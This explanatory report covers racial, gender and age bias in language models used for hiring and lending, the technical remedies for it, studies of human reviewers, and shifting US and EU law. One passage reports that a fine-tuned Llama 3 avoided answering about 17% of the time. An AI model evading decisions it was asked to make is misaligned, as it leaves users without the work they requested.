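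2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by its usual spread, $\sigma$, so that naturally large numbers would not dominate. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction, $u$, along which the groups differ:

$$\tilde d=\frac{r_+-r_-}{\sigma+\epsilon},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde d}{\lVert\tilde d\rVert}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

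3. They located the midpoint between the two groups on that direction:

$$b=\tfrac12\big(r_+\cdot u+r_-\cdot u\big)$$

4. While the model judged a résumé, they moved every activation $v$ to the midpoint and left its other components alone:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

Suppose the two groups average 3 and 1 along the direction, so the midpoint is 2. The edit sets an activation's value along that direction to 2, whether it started at 2.8 or 1.1. Later computations can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. The researchers made this edit for race and gender at every layer and every position in the text.

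Moving activations to the midpoint rather than to zero matters because zero may be far from any value the model normally produces. When Karvonen and Marks set the component to zero, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps in all four open models Karvonen and Marks tested, usually to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. These results cover the prompts with company details, where Mistral Small's racial gap had been 11 points, and a General Motors prompt with instructions to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The directions came from invented scenarios but worked on real résumés, even when the only racial cue was a college. Karvonen and Marks contrast this with an earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, which roughly halved bias but worked poorly on prompts with different wording.

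Editing the models lowered their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, by 0.1 points in Mistral Small, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. MMLU doesn't measure whether an edited model still picks the best candidates. In prompts that had produced no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

A firm can make this edit only if it can access the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models. The edit also removes a preference regardless of which group benefits. In these experiments, the unedited models favoured Black and female candidates, so the edit removed their advantage. The edit does not remove gaps that come from differences in qualifications.

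### Control vectors in lending

Cook and Kazinnik used a related method to narrow racial gaps in interest rates. They used paired sentences to extract the direction that encodes race in a model's activations, which then served as a *control vector*. Adding this vector, multiplied by $\alpha$, to the activations shifts the model's response. They chose the $\alpha$ that brought the model's answers for one group as close as possible to its unaltered answers for the other.

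The table shows the average size of the gap in basis points, in either direction, when the model had the applicant's full financial profile.

| Model | Race stated: before | After | College named: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 9.5 | 16.2 | 7.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 17.4 |
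| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 9.8 |

Across these tests and those with only a credit score, the gap shrank by about a third on average and by about 70% at best. In every test, some applicants still received different rates. When Mistral was given only an applicant's credit score and college, the average gap fell, but the number of applicants with different rates rose from 58 to 72.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Cook and Kazinnik chose $\alpha$ using the same 197 simulated applicants on whom they measured the improvement. The best $\alpha$ also varied by model and task. For Mistral, in the simplest test, it was −0.04 for interest rates and 0.08 for approvals. They write that the vectors do not impair the model's overall performance, but for this remedy they report only the gaps.

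A more basic problem is that the vector changes the answers for only one group. To use it on real applications, a lender would have to know or guess each applicant's race and process Black and white applicants differently. Affine concept editing avoids this because it applies the same operation to everyone.

### Making a model more aware of race

Sun and colleagues propose a seemingly opposite remedy. They had found that Llama 3 tended to treat "black" and "white" as colours in word-pairing tasks, which seemed to keep its learned caution about race from taking effect. They therefore trained the 8B version on 431 examples that answered ambiguous questions about "black" and "white" in terms of race.

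Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, where 50% would be neutral. Training only the first 20 of the model's 32 layers worked equally well, while training only the last 12 reduced them only to 58.7%. The model also became less likely to agree with openly stereotyped statements, and training only the early layers cut agreement from 61.1% to 11.5%.

The training also made the model avoid the question more often. It failed to give a clear answer 0.7% of the time before training, 3.7% after training on the early layers, and about 17% after training on all the layers or only the late ones. A positive statement about equality in place of a decision would be useless to an employer. Sun and colleagues did not test hiring or lending decisions, so it is unknown whether their remedy would narrow a gap between applicants.

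The two approaches conflict as general advice, but the experiments behind them don't contradict each other. In the word-pairing task, the model had barely registered race. Neutralising a race direction would have removed little, and the link between "black" and unpleasant words could have survived as an association with a colour. In the hiring experiments, the models inferred race from a name or college and used it. Making race more prominent there might have widened the gap, especially if the preference for Black candidates was already an overcorrection.

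The right remedy for a screening model therefore depends on how the model responds when race becomes more obvious. If the gap narrows, the model corrects for bias when race is obvious but not when the cue is fainter, and erasing race could disable that correction. If the gap widens, erasing race is the better choice. The dialect experiments gave some evidence that the gap widens, since naming the dialect made two of three models judge it more harshly. Nobody has yet compared the two remedies on the same applications.

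### Measuring gaps and searching for a better model

A firm can also leave the model's internals alone and choose among models according to their results. It stores group data where the screening model cannot use them, runs several candidate systems on the same applicants, and compares both accuracy and selection rates. US lenders call a system with a smaller gap that still meets the lender's needs a *less discriminatory alternative*. The search amounts to

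$$\min_f\ \text{gap}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{accuracy}(f)\ge\text{best accuracy}-\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss of accuracy that the firm will accept.

This can work because models with nearly the same accuracy often make mistakes on different people. Suppose a lender trains 50 versions of a model, and ten have almost the same AUC as the best. If the adverse impact ratios of those ten range from 0.78 to 0.88, the lender can choose the version at 0.88 and lose almost no AUC. The lender should then check that version on new applicants, because the highest of ten ratios is partly due to luck.

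With language models, the candidates can be different models, prompts or cut-offs. The choice matters, since the models in Gao and colleagues' audit had different gaps on the same applications. A lender can also create candidates deliberately. Two common methods that Sharma mentions are adjusting a model's scores after training and *adversarial debiasing*, which penalises a model during training if a second model can guess the applicant's group from the first model's output.

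People mainly disagree about how much accuracy a firm should give up to reduce bias. Some argue that a lender need not adopt a less biased alternative that fails to meet its business objective. When groups differ in creditworthiness, narrowing the gap in decisions may make predictions worse. But accuracy is a poor guide if the firm measures it against its own prejudiced decisions.

All of this requires group data, which redaction tends to discard. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking users for their gender in 2021 and removed names and photographs from recruiters' search results. It later introduced software that recommends candidates by comparing the text of CVs and job postings. Kaya and Bogers (*Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, 2026) had to infer gender from first names to check the recommendations for bias. They used about 600,000 older records in which people had stated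 their gender. The method assigned a gender to 94.5% of people and was almost always right.

Kaya and Bogers found that women were 64% as likely as men to be among the 100 candidates that Jobindex's software recommended for a job. They suspect that the software learned from a period when recruiters still saw names and photographs. The comparison covers everyone with a CV online, whatever their qualifications, so the mix of vacancies could also explain some of the gap. The researchers could measure the gap this way only because Jobindex kept names in its database when it removed them from the search results.

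Estimates of race are less reliable, and they can hide the proxies a firm is looking for. Sharma describes an estimator that gives every member of a group a 90% probability of membership and everyone else 10%. If 95% of the people who share a value in some field belong to the group, their estimates average only 86%, and a test with a 95% threshold misses the proxy. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem when the field is a postcode and the estimator itself uses addresses.

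### Whether human reviewers correct the model

Many firms rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a University of Washington study with 528 online participants. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for a job. Two candidates were qualified white men, two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. After a first round without help, participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI.

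Choosing three people from two balanced pairs always gave one group the majority. The table shows the estimated probability that white candidates were the majority.

| AI recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Recommend only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
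| Recommend only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices closely matched the AI's, with no statistically significant difference. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 points less likely to favour white candidates for high-paid jobs when the AI recommended only candidates from the other group. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift some choices against stereotypes by about 13 points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

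The four candidates were equally good, so people lost nothing by following the AI, and a slight lean was enough to decide most of the choices. The experiment is good evidence that a biased model can settle close decisions, but it doesn't show that people would accept a clearly worse candidate on the model's advice.

Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants, and paid them if their choices performed well. Some received advice from a model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and others from the version without those fields. The researchers told each group whether its model might lead to discrimination.

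The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Without advice, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair model eliminated the preference for women but not the one for Germans, while the discriminatory model turned the preference for women into a preference for men. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a model.

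The results from Jobindex are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies for which recruiters could use or ignore the software's recommendations. When recruiters ignored the recommendations, they contacted women at 81% of the rate at which they contacted men. When they looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates, they contacted women at 85% of the rate for men. Automatically contacting the software's top choices would have reduced this to 70%.

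Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, so the difference between 81% and 85% may reflect the kinds of jobs involved. Kaya also works for Jobindex. A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Women's relative rate was 71% among the software's top choices, 79% among the recommended candidates whom recruiters contacted, and 88% among those whom recruiters later found in their own searches. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for balance, though it is unclear how, since the search results hid gender.

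Human review may become a weaker check as the software improves. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better, apparently because they paid less attention. The Danish recruiters could also add candidates the software had missed. Reviewers who see only a system's shortlist can remove weak candidates but cannot add good ones the model rejected.

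## Whether leaving out the attribute is a legal defence

In a US lawsuit over disparate treatment, a firm has a strong defence if it deleted race, sex and age from applications before its model received them. That defence does not work against a claim of disparate impact, which concerns a practice's effects. How far deleting these fields protects a firm therefore depends on who can still bring disparate-impact claims, and that has changed a great deal since April 2025.

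### Employment law in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over.

An employer that deletes a field can still commit disparate treatment by deliberately using a substitute. In Hazen Paper v. Biggins (1993), the Supreme Court held that dismissing a man to stop his pension from vesting was not in itself age discrimination, because the pension depended on years of service. But it left room for a claim against an employer that used pension status as a stand-in for age. By the same reasoning, a rule against anyone who graduated before 2000 is risky if the employer wrote it to avoid older people. It is much less clear what counts as intent when a language model uses a substitute that nobody at the firm chose or knew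 about.

Disparate impact goes back to Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for jobs that people could do without one. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The law firm Hinckley Allen describes a three-step test. The applicant must show that a particular practice has an unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business ...". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that works equally well and has a less unequal effect.

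Suppose a model reads résumés with the names redacted and shortlists 30% of white applicants and 18% of Black applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.6. The employer shows that people the model scores highly do the job better. The applicants then show that another prompt predicts performance equally well with a ratio of 0.9, and the employer refuses to switch. The applicants should win, and redacting the names makes no difference at any step.

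Older applicants have a weaker claim. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), an employer can defend a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. In two federal appeals circuits, the Seventh and the Eleventh, job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims about age. Workday, a maker of recruitment software, has pressed this point in its own defence, according to the trade publication HR Dive.

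### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints of job discrimination, then planned to close nearly all pending charges based only on unintentional discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that these workers were to receive letters giving them 90 days to sue. The workers could still sue, but they would have to prove their claims without the agency's help.

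In June 2026, the Justice Department told the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. Under the department's reading, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose, a much lower standard than business necessity. According to a passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), employers would be liable only when unequal effects strongly suggest intentional discrimination. If courts adopted that view, redacting race would come close to being a defence, because an employer could cite it as evidence that it never meant to use race.

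The opinion binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out, so courts do not have to adopt it. It does not change the statute or earlier rulings, and applicants can still sue.

The EEOC is also close to withdrawing its part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that set the 0.8 warning level for the adverse impact ratio. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review. In its published agenda, the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines, according to National Law Review. The 0.8 level was never part of Title VII, so withdrawing it would remove a convenient benchmark without changing the legal test.

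Employers now have to decide whether to keep checking their tools for unintentional bias, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates that decision. An employer that stops checking saves money and creates no awkward records, but if applicants sue, it will have no figures of its own to answer them with.

### Mobley v. Workday

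The most closely watched lawsuit over AI hiring is against Workday rather than the employers that use its software. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down.

The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes two of the tools. The first, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application and grades the match, for example "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley alleges that the second, Workday Assessment Connector, can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend them less often, as a screener trained on prejudiced past decisions would. Workday's lawyers told the court that this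 tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features, but they offered no evidence for that at the time.

In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company acts as an agent of the employers. The law firm Akin says her decision relied heavily on the allegation that employers had handed much of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to the software. The EEOC had supported Mobley on this question, citing AI guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

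On 16 May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a *collective*, a group of people who opt in to a joint lawsuit. Workday had objected that employers use its tools differently and that applicants differ in their qualifications. Lin replied that the central question was the same for all of them: whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40. At this stage she considered only whether the claim was plausible, and left a closer look at the evidence for later.

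Workday then argued that the ADEA doesn't allow applicants to bring such a claim. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). An appeals court could therefore still end the age claim after years of litigation.

On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed a plaintiff to add a claim explicitly about proxies, which alleges that hiring software can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. The lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she allowed it because it fell within the changes she had already permitted. She did not rule on whether the software makes such inferences. She also allowed claims under California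 law, since Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there, but dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates. The current dispute is about who may sue together. The plaintiffs want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed this and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which links to both court filings, says Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

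Workday argues that, for the overwhelming majority of those 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored or ranked them. It adds that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence for either side, because most job applications end that way with or without AI. Comparing rejection rates by age would be more informative, but Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contain no ages.

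If that is right, the missing attribute may help Workday in practice even though it is no defence in law. A plaintiff has to prove an unequal effect, which is difficult without knowing who belongs to which group. The plaintiffs could try to estimate ages from graduation dates or work histories, but they would then have to defend those estimates.

### Credit law in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, among other grounds. Regulation B, which implements the Act, partly requires lenders to leave these attributes out, because outside mortgages they generally may not ask applicants about race or sex. They may ask in order to test their own compliance, under conditions set by the regulation. Lenders to small businesses must also comply, from 1 January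 2028, with a separate CFPB rule that requires them to collect data.

The rules on age are less strict. A lender may use age in a statistically sound credit-scoring system as long as it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over, so leaving age out is only one way to comply.

When a lender refuses an application, it must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be specific and, under the official commentary on Regulation B, must describe the factors the lender actually considered. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards is not enough. A vague reason such as "other", which some models produced more often for minority neighbourhoods, would be hard to defend.

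A specific reason can also be wrong. A model might refuse a loan because of the applicant's neighbourhood but give "insufficient income" as the reason. The income may be low, but if the model would have approved an applicant with the same income in another neighbourhood, the notice leaves out the deciding factor. To find this out, the lender would have to change the neighbourhood on the application and rerun it, since the model's explanation may not mention it.

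For decades, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removes the test, effective 21 July. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the bureau had never before taken the position that ECOA excludes disparate-impact claims, and that it adopted the rule as proposed although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it.

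In May, two housing and community groups and two companies sued to overturn the rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. They argue that Congress meant ECOA to cover disparate impact. The companies sell statistical analysis and software for fair-lending compliance (Mayer Brown 2026), so they have a commercial interest in the old rule as well as knowledge of how lenders used it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig thinks it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

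Even under the rule, a mortgage lender whose model never receives an applicant's race can face a disparate-impact claim. Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this law allows such claims. For car loans or credit cards, leaving out the attribute will protect a lender much better if the CFPB's reading survives, although choosing a proxy in order to exclude a group would still be disparate treatment.

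### A college's default rate as a proxy

States can enforce their own laws. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. One input to its refinancing model was the *cohort default rate* of the applicant's college, the share of its former students who default on their federal loans.

The state alleged that using a college's default rate put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Suppose two graduates have the same income, debts and payment record, but 12% of borrowers from the first one's college default, compared with 3% from the other's. The first graduate gets a worse score because of other borrowers' defaults. If Black students more often attend colleges with high default rates, this lowers Black applicants' scores more on average.

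Earnest could have answered that the college default rate helps predict repayment. That might justify using it, but only if the rate still improves the prediction once the model has the applicant's own finances. The state also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to test its models and to set up written controls over them. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether using the college default rate was unlawful.

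### Rules on proxies and testing

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use postal codes as a proxy for protected groups in hiring and other employment decisions. It also forbids them to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, whatever its inputs. This second rule matters more for language models, which can infer the same information from a school or a street name.

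California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. They also make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant to its defence. That gives employers a reason to measure gaps that the federal government no longer pursues. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026.

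New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools each year, and to publish selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. Deleting those fields from a tool's input does not exempt it. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. The audits don't have to cover age or disability, so they would not address the main claim against Workday.

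Mills gives the penalty as up to $1,500 per violation per day, but in practice the risk of paying it has been small. The state comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in the law's first two years. The agency reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

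Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It called for developers of high-risk systems and the firms that use them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in lending as well as hiring. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for further changes. President Trump criticised the law in a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

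### The European Union

In the EU, leaving out the attribute is not a defence to a claim of *indirect discrimination*, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. EU directives prohibit indirect discrimination by race and sex in employment and in services such as credit, but by age, disability and religion only in employment.

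The 2015 case CHEZ concerned a neighbourhood that served as a proxy for ethnicity. A Bulgarian electricity company mounted its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district and at normal height elsewhere. It said tampering was common in the district. A shopkeeper there complained, although she was not Roma herself. The EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on ethnic discrimination could protect her too, since the practice burdened her along with her neighbours. It added that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to ethnicity. A lender that penalises everyone in a district could face the same argument.

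The AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply even if no one proves discrimination. Software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or assesses people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. Providers must examine their data for possible biases and take steps to prevent them, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers and lenders must assign trained people to that oversight, and lenders must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system.

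Checking for bias by ethnicity, religion or health requires data that EU privacy law generally forbids firms to process. The AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, but only where processing the data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the provider cannot do so with other data, including synthetic data. The provider must restrict access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Sex and age are not specially protected categories, so testing for bias by sex or age does not need the exception.

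As passed, the Act applies the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for hiring and credit until 2 December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed extending the exception for sensitive data to firms that use AI systems, which would let employers do their own testing of models they buy.

### When correcting a gap is itself discrimination

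If a US firm uses race or sex to close an outcome gap, that may itself be disparate treatment. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who had lost their chance of promotion. It held that an employer may take such a race-conscious step only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large gap alone is not enough, since the exam might be job-related and have no better alternative.

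Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores, or to use different cut-offs, by race or sex. If a model's scores count as an employment test, using a cut-off of 70 for one group and 60 for another is unlawful, even if people who score 60 in the second group do the job as well as people who score 70 in the first.

In a separate opinion agreeing with the Ricci decision, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that disparate-impact law might conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department's opinion builds on that argument. The department argues that if employers are liable whenever their results are unequal, their safest course is to select by race until the results are equal, so the law pushes them towards the discrimination it forbids.

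In a response summarised by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the federal employment agencies say that the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated the two prohibitions as compatible and that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion. The text of the law partly supports them, since an employer is not liable for unequal results alone and can justify a practice that the job requires. The department's argument about incentives is stronger. Defending a practice in court is expensive, and a cautious employer may prefer to avoid any gap that would invite a lawsuit.

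The Ricci majority also said that, before using a test, employers may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. This favours choosing among models or prompts in advance over changing individual results afterwards. A control vector applied to only one race is therefore hard to defend, while affine concept editing looks safer because it treats every application alike. Choosing the model with the smallest gap between groups falls somewhere between the two, because the firm uses group data to choose the model but not to judge any one person. How courts would treat that choice remains uncertain.

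Federal agencies have narrowed the legal protection for explicit preferences. In June 2026, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on them in good faith (Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026)). The CFPB's April rule restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and for-profit lenders can no longer use certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies (Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026)).

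A firm can run into the same problem without trying to correct anything. Several recent models slightly favour Black-sounding names. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that members of a majority group need no extra evidence to bring a Title VII claim, so a white applicant could challenge this preference on the same terms as a Black applicant challenging the reverse. The applicant would still have to show intent, which would be difficult if the employer did not know about the preference, but easier if the employer had found it in its own audit and kept using the model with the names left in.
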